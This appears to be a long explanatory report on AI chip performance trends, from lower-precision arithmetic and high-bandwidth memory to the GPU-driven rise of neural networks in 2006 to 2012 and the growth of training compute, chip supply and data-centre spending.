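The B200 is 9,000 times as fast as Intel's chip. It uses 16 times the power and computes with numbers an eighth as long. If halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, those two changes explain a factor of about 130. The remaining factor of about 70 comes from smaller transistors and better design.

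In 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is only about six times as energy-efficient as Intel's chip from fifteen years earlier. This understates the progress, because Intel's 62-watt figure included almost no memory and the H100's designers cared much more about shorter formats. The most efficient 32-bit chip in Epoch's 2023 data, NVIDIA's L40, was nineteen times as efficient as Intel's. Even so, most of the improvement between the first and last columns depends on AI researchers' discovery that neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic.

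As transistors shrank, the number on an AI chip doubled every 2.9 years in Epoch's 2023 data, with a range of 2.5 to 3.3, and reached 80 billion on the H100. Clock speed, the number of steps a circuit takes per second, did not change significantly. Chips became faster by doing more operations at once.

**Larger and multiple dies.** A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The machines that print the most advanced circuits can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the largest dies have reached that limit. Manufacturers now join several dies in one package, and each Blackwell chip has two. They can add more, but two dies cost roughly twice as much as one and use about twice the power, so speed per dollar and per watt improves little. The main gain is faster connections between the dies.

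**Matrix units**, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, so the chip spends less energy and space on handling instructions and moving data. On the H100, a 19-bit format that runs on the matrix units is about 7 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the 16-bit format is 15 times as fast, and the 8-bit format is 30 times as fast. Going from 19 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8 only doubles the speed each time, so most of the sevenfold gain must come from the matrix units rather than the shorter format. A manufacturer gets a gain of this size only once, when it moves most of the arithmetic onto such units.

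**Lower precision.** In the 2023 study, 16-bit matrix arithmetic was on average 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 4-bit arithmetic was 18 times as fast. Part of this speedup comes from matrix units. Going from 32 to 4 bits took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Epoch's overview concludes that formats have "little or no room to shrink further".

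Chips have become faster partly by using more power, which has risen from tens of watts to about a thousand per chip. Better cooling may allow more. But the added power raises electricity bills and requires more equipment to deliver it and remove the heat.

Adding transistors is the main way manufacturers can still repeatedly improve chips. If the number of transistors keeps doubling every 2.9 years, it will grow by 27 per cent a year, close to the 26 per cent a year by which the energy efficiency of 32-bit arithmetic improved. A similar rate is a reasonable guess for progress per chip once the gains from matrix units and short formats run out, though new designs could beat it. OpenAI has reported that its Jalapeno chip is more power-efficient than the GB300, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, notes that OpenAI ran the tests itself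 and that NVIDIA had already superseded the GB300.

Physics also limits the energy per operation. Switching a transistor takes energy in proportion to the electric charge it holds and the voltage. Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. Voltages have fallen only slowly since then, because below a certain voltage transistors leak too much current when they are off. This is why clock speeds stopped rising.

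The theoretical limit is much further away. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and the B200 uses about 40 million times that for each 4-bit operation. Ordinary circuits can't close most of this gap, because one multiplication passes through many logic gates, each gate needs far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and the chip must also charge the wires that carry the numbers. Voltage and wires already constrain chips that are still far from Landauer's limit.

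### From stacked chips to high-bandwidth memory

Intel had planned to stack memory directly against the processor, but manufacturers of AI chips mostly settled on a compromise called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack memory dies, connect them with the through-silicon vias that IBM was developing in 2007, and place the stack beside the processor on a base with very fine wiring. This keeps the memory away from the hottest part of the chip while still giving each stack more than a thousand data connections.

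AMD sold the first graphics card with HBM in 2015. The card had 4 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about half a terabyte per second. NVIDIA used the second generation of HBM in the P100 a year later. AI chips did not reach the terabyte per second that Intel had described in 2006 until the end of the 2010s, although Intel had expected its research to produce results within five to ten years.

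| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Peak speed (teraflops) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2007 | Graphics memory | 0.077 | 0.5 (32-bit) | 7 |
| P100, 2016 | HBM2 | 0.73 | 21 (16-bit) | 29 |
| A100, 2020 | HBM2e | 2.0 | 312 (16-bit) | 153 |
| H100, 2022 | HBM3 | 3.35 | 990 (16-bit) | 296 |
| B200, 2024 | HBM3e | 8 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 281 |
| Rubin, 2026 | HBM4 | 19.2 | 4,000 (16-bit) | 208 |

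The last column shows the bend in the roofline, which rose about 40-fold between 2007 and 2022. Most of that increase came after 2016, as NVIDIA added matrix units and arithmetic speed rose much faster than bandwidth.

Since the H100, bandwidth has grown 5.7-fold in four years, doubling every 1.6 years, while 16-bit speed has grown fourfold, so bandwidth has caught up a little. The 2023 study's doubling time of four years is therefore out of date for the leading chips. But bandwidth is still falling behind in the shortest formats. Rubin's 4-bit training speed is about 18 times the H100's 8-bit speed, which is the H100's fastest. Rubin can fetch only about 11 times as many of these numbers per second, because it has 5.7 times the bandwidth and each number takes half the space.

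Memory capacity has also grown. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). That is 288 times as much memory as the Tesla card had, and the H100 had 80 gigabytes in 2022. Some of the recent growth comes from larger packages with room for more stacks of HBM. Adding stacks is expensive because HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. HBM is also scarce, and Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90 per cent of the HBM produced in 2025.

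### What peak speeds and chip prices leave out

All of these trends use the peak speeds on manufacturers' data sheets. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, compared reported training times with those expected at peak speed, and found that a speed of about 27 per cent of peak fitted the real runs best. The growth rates still hold if that share stays constant, but if memory and the links between chips keep falling behind arithmetic speed, the share will fall and real progress will be slower than the data sheets suggest.

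Peak speed can also greatly understate progress in running finished models. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work through long tasks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this index, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Linking 72 of the same chips in a rack instead of 8 nearly doubles the capacity per chip.

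Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* that the same index puts the GB300 at 8 times the capacity of an H200. The H200 must therefore have about three times the capacity of an H100. The two have the same processor, and the main difference is the H200's memory, which holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80 and has 43 per cent more bandwidth. The difference matters so much because each request in the modelled task includes about 262,000 tokens of earlier text, which the chip has to keep in memory, and only about 1,000 new tokens.

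These figures are modelled. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. But Forkast reports that in a separate benchmark, GB300 racks ran roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, an even larger gain than the index predicts. The improvement from the GB300 to Rubin looks smaller, at about 2.2 times the capacity per chip on Epoch's index.

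Prices are a problem too, because they include the seller's profit. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips in Epoch's price-performance data. Epoch estimates that the components in four large designers' chips cost about $53 billion that year. The two figures cover slightly different sets of chips, but the gap is wide enough that a change in NVIDIA's profit margin could affect price-performance as much as a new generation of chips does.

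Neither figure includes the rest of a data centre, such as the networking, ordinary processors, cooling, power supply and building. If those costs stay the same for each chip, doubling a chip's speed at the same price also spreads them over twice as much computation. But if they rise with the chip's power consumption and the bandwidth of its connections, the total cost of computation falls more slowly than the chips' price-performance suggests. For example, if chips make up half the cost of a system and the other costs stay the same for each unit of computation, doubling the chips' price-performance cuts the total cost of computation by only a quarter.

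## How graphics processors changed neural network research, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 most computer vision researchers designed their systems by hand and had little interest in neural networks. By about 2014 most of them had switched to neural networks, and the experiments that changed their minds ran on graphics cards made for video games. This period is a test of whether faster chips change what researchers do or only how quickly they do it, but it is a single case with no comparison case.

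### The first speed-ups

Much of the early work used convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. They need far fewer weights than a fully connected network, in which every neuron has its own weight for every pixel. In 2006 a programmer could run these calculations on a graphics card only by writing them as drawing operations, using the small programs that normally set the colour of each pixel. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) did this for character recognition in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. Rewriting the convolutions as matrix multiplications made their program 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor. Using the graphics card raised this to 3.1 to 4.1 times, a further gain of only about a third.

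From 2007, CUDA let programmers run calculations on graphics processors without writing them as graphics operations. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared a GTX 280, a gaming graphics card with 240 cores and 1 gigabyte of memory, with a dual-core processor running well-optimised software. The table shows how long each took to train single layers of different sizes on a million examples. In the "overlapping patches" design, each group of neurons receives input from only a small square of the image.

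| Layer | Parameters | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| Fully connected | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| Fully connected | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| Fully connected | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |
| Overlapping patches | 28 million | 9 hours | 57 minutes | 9 |
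| Overlapping patches | 54 million | 18 hours | 107 minutes | 10 |

Raina and colleagues attribute their highest speed-ups, which reached a factor of 70, to large matrices, which keep more of the graphics card busy. Their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown on larger layers contributed more. From the layer with 4.2 million parameters to the one with 37 million, the card's time per parameter fell by only 15 per cent, while the CPU's rose 3.6-fold.

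Using a graphics card, Raina and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. The earlier deep belief networks they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, 99.5 per cent of which was spent moving data to and from the card, so they kept all the parameters on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches. They measured only running time and did not test whether the bigger networks performed better.

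In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke reported using CUDA to train convolutional networks about a hundred times faster. CUDA accounts for only part of the increase from a factor of four to a factor of a hundred, because the cards had also improved and each group compared its card with a different CPU program.

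### A question that ordinary processors could not answer

Researchers at the time had good reason to distrust deep networks, because the error signal shrinks at each layer as back-propagation passes it backward during training. Many thought that a deep network would learn well only with extra tricks, such as training each layer separately first. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) whether deep networks really failed or just needed more training time.

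"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) reports results for five fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A GTX 280 graphics card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The best network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train. Without the card, training would have taken about half a year.

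Cireşan and colleagues' largest network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, against 39 for the best earlier method. The difference could be chance, but they had matched a much more complicated method with an algorithm from the 1980s. Errors fell from 49 to 35 as their networks grew from 1.3 million to 12 million weights, except that a nine-layer network with 8.9 million made 44. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They had also relied on a known trick, distorting the training images slightly before every pass so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

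The group then moved on to convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) wrote a GPU program that let them freely change the network's design, and got the best published results on two sets of small photographs (*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*). A month later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reduced the MNIST error to 0.31 per cent by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*), but most vision researchers kept using their existing methods.

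### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of 15 million photographs from the web. Workers paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted them into about 22,000 categories. From 2010, ImageNet's creators ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1.2 million training images and 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses.

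In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. It had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. Their winning entry averaged seven such networks, two of which had first trained on the full 15 million images, and reduced the error to 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2 per cent. In 2017, they recalled that the field had switched to deep networks in the year or two after this result.

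The cards' memory limited the size of the network. Each card had 3 gigabytes, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each card and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. This reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a narrower network on a single card, but that was a small part of the lead over the runner-up.

Several other things had to be in place:

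- **Data.** Earlier sets of labelled photographs had tens of thousands of images. Krizhevsky and colleagues later called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".
- **A better activation function**, the simple function that each neuron applies to its sum. Older networks used an S-shaped curve, which flattens out at both ends and makes learning slow. The rectified linear unit outputs max(0, x) instead. In a test on a smaller network, it reached the same training error in a sixth of the steps. At the pace of the time, chips needed about six years to improve that much.
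- **Regularisation**, which stops a network from merely memorising its training images. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step. The group also cropped, mirrored and recoloured the images. Without the cropping and mirroring, they would have had to use a much smaller network.

Some of these techniques themselves depended on graphics processors. Dropout, for example, roughly doubled the number of training steps, which is easier to accept when a run takes days rather than months.

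Other groups' results help show that the jump in accuracy required both the large set of images and the fast chips. The runner-up had the same ImageNet photographs. On the 2010 version of the contest, methods with hand-designed features had reduced the error rate only from 28.2 to 25.7 per cent since the contest ended, while the new network reached 17.0 per cent, so the data alone did not produce the jump. Cireşan and colleagues had fast graphics cards and deep networks in 2010 and 2011 but only small sets of images, and their records did not change the field's direction.

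### What would have happened without the cards

Cireşan and colleagues found that an older graphics card was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. If the GTX 580 had the same advantage, training one of the 2012 networks on a single ordinary processor would have taken more than a year. No small group would have tried that, let alone trained dozens of variants to find a design that worked.

Google could afford to use many processors at once. Dean et al. (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, trained networks with over a billion parameters on large clusters of ordinary processors and got the best results at the time on a version of ImageNet with 21,000 categories. One such experiment used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, then trained networks of comparable size in a couple of days on three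 machines, each with four graphics cards made for games. With 16 machines, they trained a network with 11 billion parameters.

Besides fast cards, Coates and colleagues needed the fast links between machines that supercomputers use. A card could compute the gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending that gradient to another machine over an ordinary office network would have taken at least eight seconds.

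Google's results make it likely that large neural networks would have succeeded without graphics cards, but later and with fewer researchers able to build them. Coates and colleagues thought that most researchers could not afford 1,000 machines. How much later is unclear, because Google's engineers knew about the earlier results on graphics cards and might not have built their system without that encouragement.

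### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from cases like this one. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He says researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in their own understanding of the problem. That knowledge helps at first and then stops helping, while the price of computation keeps falling. Search and learning win in the end because they keep improving with more computation. Besides vision, Sutton cites chess, Go and speech recognition.

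Cireşan and colleagues' plain network had no built-in assumptions about images, but it matched the 0.35 per cent error rate of their convolutional network on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, hand-designed features performed much worse than learned ones.

But the ImageNet winner contained plenty of human knowledge. A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that people design convolutional networks specifically to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose the network's structure and label its training images, he argued, so human ingenuity has only moved elsewhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues partly support this view. They wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so their model needed "lots of prior knowledge". Sutton accepts that convolution is one of the few notions modern vision systems keep. He and Brooks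 therefore disagree about how much knowledge to build in, and the trend favours Sutton. Brooks also argued that Moore's law was ending, but the price-performance of AI chips has continued to rise quickly since 2019.

A more serious weakness is that the rule is much easier to apply in hindsight. Deep belief networks were general, learned from data and ran up to 73 times faster on a graphics card, so in 2009 they fitted Sutton's rule exactly, but the network that won in 2012 did not use them. A researcher could have used the rule to choose learning over hand-built features, but not to choose a learning method or predict how many years that method would take to succeed.

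### The Hardware Lottery

Hooker (2020) points out in *The Hardware Lottery* that computation gets cheaper only for the calculations that the available chips do well, whereas Sutton treats all computation alike. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and their software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example, and unsuitable hardware held them back at first. Researchers had combined convolution with back-propagation by 1989, but the processors of the time handled large matrix multiplications poorly. Companies built parallel computers in the 1980s, but mostly for the logic programs that dominated AI, and the few chips designed for neural networks had too few buyers to survive. Video games then created a mass market for graphics processors, which happened to be good at multiplying matrices. Hooker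 calls this a "hardware fluke".

Experiments from these years gave direct evidence that graphics cards favoured some network designs over others. In Raina and colleagues' tests, a layer of overlapping patches with 54 million parameters took about half as long as a fully connected layer with 45 million on a conventional processor, but almost four times as long on a graphics card. Researchers who switched to the card therefore had a new reason to prefer fully connected layers, whichever kind learned better. Coates and colleagues changed their network so that blocks of neurons took input from the same part of the image, because the card could then process them using ordinary matrix multiplications. The 2012 ImageNet network was split down the middle because of the limited memory on a games card.

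This history doesn't show that neural networks won only by luck. They were more accurate than the alternatives on the same images, and Google got good results with them on ordinary processors, which were supposed to hold them back. Rival methods could use graphics cards too. Raina and colleagues mention a 2008 graphics card program for support vector machines, then one of the main alternatives. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The modern example in Hooker's essay is capsule networks, an alternative design for vision that runs very slowly on GPUs. Their slowness makes them harder to study, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have won.

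*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can also direct hardware design, and after 2012 chip makers began to build their products around neural networks. This makes a new hardware lottery more likely. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers may lead the field to neglect methods that would be better in the long run, such as diffusion, which generates text by refining a whole passage step by step instead of writing it word by word.

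### Five years from chip to result

NVIDIA released CUDA to the public in February 2007, more than five years before the ImageNet result in the autumn of 2012. The wait for faster chips accounts for little of that gap. The two GTX 580s used for the ImageNet result had about six times the peak speed of one 2007 Tesla card and four times its memory. Four Tesla cards, costing about $6,000 in total, would have had enough memory for the 2012 network and, judging by peak speed, could have trained it in eight or nine days. Slower communication between the cards might have stretched that to a few weeks.

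In 2007, researchers still lacked the other things that Krizhevsky and colleagues later used. ImageNet appeared in 2009 and its contest began in 2010. The papers that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite for rectified linear units and dropout are from 2010 and 2012, respectively. Someone also had to write fast convolution programs for graphics processors, and enough people had to believe that deep networks were worth the trouble. Faster computation helped with all of this except collecting the photographs, because it let researchers try more ideas, but the progress took time.

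A chip announcement is therefore weak evidence that AI is about to improve if the methods and data needed to take advantage of the chip don't exist yet. It is also hard to tell which announcements matter. Intel mentioned artificial intelligence in its 2007 announcement, but NVIDIA's chips were the ones that mattered.

The five-year lag comes from one case, and it should be much shorter for a chip that runs existing programs faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results would improve if they waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. By 2015, better hardware, deeper networks and other technical advances had cut the error by another factor of three. The lag could be longer than five years for an unfamiliar kind of chip with no software or suitable method. Hooker estimates a lead time of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials, and training on it could begin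 only after that.

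## Why training compute has grown faster than chips have improved

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was trained on two GPUs. Google trained one network on 800 GPUs in 2016, and Meta trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing speed a dollar buys has grown by at most about 50% a year. Laboratories made up most of the difference by spending more.

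### Calculating the compute of a training run

The total for any run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

The peak speed has to be the one for the number format the run uses, and the training time is in seconds.

Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens at a utilisation of about 40 per cent. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run required 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16,384 of them at 40 per cent utilisation do 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, the run would take about 68 days without interruptions.

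Outsiders use the same two calculations to estimate runs that companies say little about. If they know the model's size and the amount of data, they multiply the two together and then by 6. If they know the hardware and the dates, they multiply the four factors, assuming a typical utilisation. For many recent models, they lack the inputs for either calculation. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

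An error in one model's compute estimate has little effect on the measured trend. If the estimate at one end of a five-year period is off by a factor of two, a true growth rate of 5× a year will appear to be about 4.4× or 5.7×. Models missing from the published data are a bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell whether growth has slowed since 2025.

### Growth since the 1950s

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010. This was close to the pace of Moore's law, so better chips could account for nearly all of the growth. After deep learning took off, training compute doubled about every six months. From about 2016, a few large companies trained models far bigger than everyone else's, and the compute used for these models grew more slowly.

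Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many models and again found that training compute grew about 4× a year. Among the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed to 4.2× a year around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that earlier experiments had been small relative to existing hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly without building more. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The 4.2× figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3×.

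Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4× a year would have predicted the training compute of the largest models in 2023 fairly well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At that growth rate, the largest model would have taken 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023. Epoch estimates that the record holders in those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

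Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent range is 4× to 6× a year. The record for training compute has grown slightly more slowly. Grok 4 came out about five years after GPT-3 and used about 1,700 times as much compute, which is growth of 4.3× a year.

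### Better chips and more spending

Training compute has grown about 5× a year, mostly because developers have spent more on each training run. Epoch estimates that training costs grew 3.5× a year. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, grew 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. Because the rates multiply, each factor's share of the growth is calculated with logarithms. Log 1.49 / log 5 is about 0.25, so better chips supplied about a quarter of the growth. At these rates, a dollar would buy about 7 times as much computation after five years, while the budget for a run would grow more than 500-fold.

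However, the fivefold growth goes back to 2020, while the 1.49× covers only 2023 to 2025, when buyers switched to NVIDIA's much better Blackwell chips. With the 1.35× a year that Epoch has used for the longer trend, the chips' share falls to 19 per cent.

A second calculation divides the growth by physical quantities instead of dollars. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018:

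| Factor | Growth per year | 80% range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

These three rates multiply to 3.6× a year. This is less than the 4.2× Epoch measured for training compute over the same period, because developers disclosed different factors for different models. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models had usable figures.

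The chips' share is about a quarter here too, but speed per chip is a different measure from price-performance. A new chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much doubles speed per chip but leaves price-performance unchanged. The first calculation also counts training time as spending, because a laboratory pays for every hour it uses a chip.

Both calculations divide the growth in training compute among its sources, but neither estimates how much compute would have grown if chips had stopped improving in 2020. Companies would have got less compute for each extra dollar and might have raised their budgets more slowly. If so, better chips were responsible for more than a quarter of the growth.

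### Longer training runs

A laboratory can double the compute of a run by training for twice as long on the same chips, but at some point it would do better to start later. Suppose it wants a finished model on a fixed date and begins T years beforehand. An earlier start gives it more time but commits it to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the useful computation by the deadline is proportional to

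T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when T = 1/g. If each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35, then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years (8.6 months).

Epoch AI gives the same estimate, with a range of 6 to 14 months. It found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

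Laboratories could compensate by using more chips for each run. They can also partly get around the limit by adding new chips during a run. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length for a run, to under six months at 6× a year, the top of Epoch's range.

### The total supply of chips

Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one as 1,979 teraflops of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

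The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is still slowing, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrive in volume.

Better chips explain more of the growth in the total supply of computing power than of the growth in the largest training runs. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Combined with the yearly improvement in chips, that makes the supply grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). By that calculation, better chips account for more than two-fifths of the growth in supply. The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply because leading laboratories have taken a growing share of it and kept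 their chips on each run for longer.

The same two effects can appear within a single quarter. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also about a fifth more powerful on average.

Memory bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic speed across the industry. The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1× a year and reached about 70 million terabytes per second at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This rate is for the accumulated stock, so it is not comparable with the 2.5× for quarterly sales. Dividing the stock's 8-bit speed by its bandwidth gives about 570 operations per byte, close to the 590 of a single H100.

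Individual sites have grown even faster than quarterly sales. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million. If all of it ran at 30 per cent of its 16-bit peak, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks.

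Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five leading laboratories used in December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
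| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five laboratories together had about 6.1 million chips. Installing chips takes one or two quarters, so probably 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by then, and the laboratories had roughly 40 to 50 per cent of those. Cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that choose advertisements and videos used much of the rest. The laboratories' figures also include the chips that serve their customers, which took about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025.

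The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted these figures to computing capacity using the power consumption of the chips OpenAI probably had. Power grew about threefold a year and computing capacity about fourfold, and the difference comes from chips that do more per watt.

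### Packaging and memory

Manufacturers can't yet make as many AI chips as companies want to buy. The shortage began with packaging, the step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American chip designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to 80 to 85 per cent.

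HBM became the bottleneck in 2025, when the four designers moved to chips that need more of it. NVIDIA's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. New American export controls had just cut off Chinese buyers, but the designers' extra demand still absorbed nearly all of the supply. All three makers of HBM have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

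Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The prices are uncertain, and in the worst case the late-2025 share could be as low as 54 per cent or as high as 73 per cent. The four chip designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

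The processors themselves have been easier to get, because the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced circuits. The rest went into phones, computers and other products, so the designers could outbid other buyers instead of waiting for new factories. Outbidding them may get harder as Rubin moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI takes up more of the capacity.

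### Electricity and construction time

AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips use less power for the same computation, but laboratories have expanded much faster than efficiency has improved, as OpenAI's threefold annual growth in power shows.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will hold the largest training runs of 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the size of Colossus 2. If the largest data centre's capacity kept doubling every seven months from its November 2026 level, it would be about 6 million by then. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the growth of single data centres is about to slow.

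### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building.

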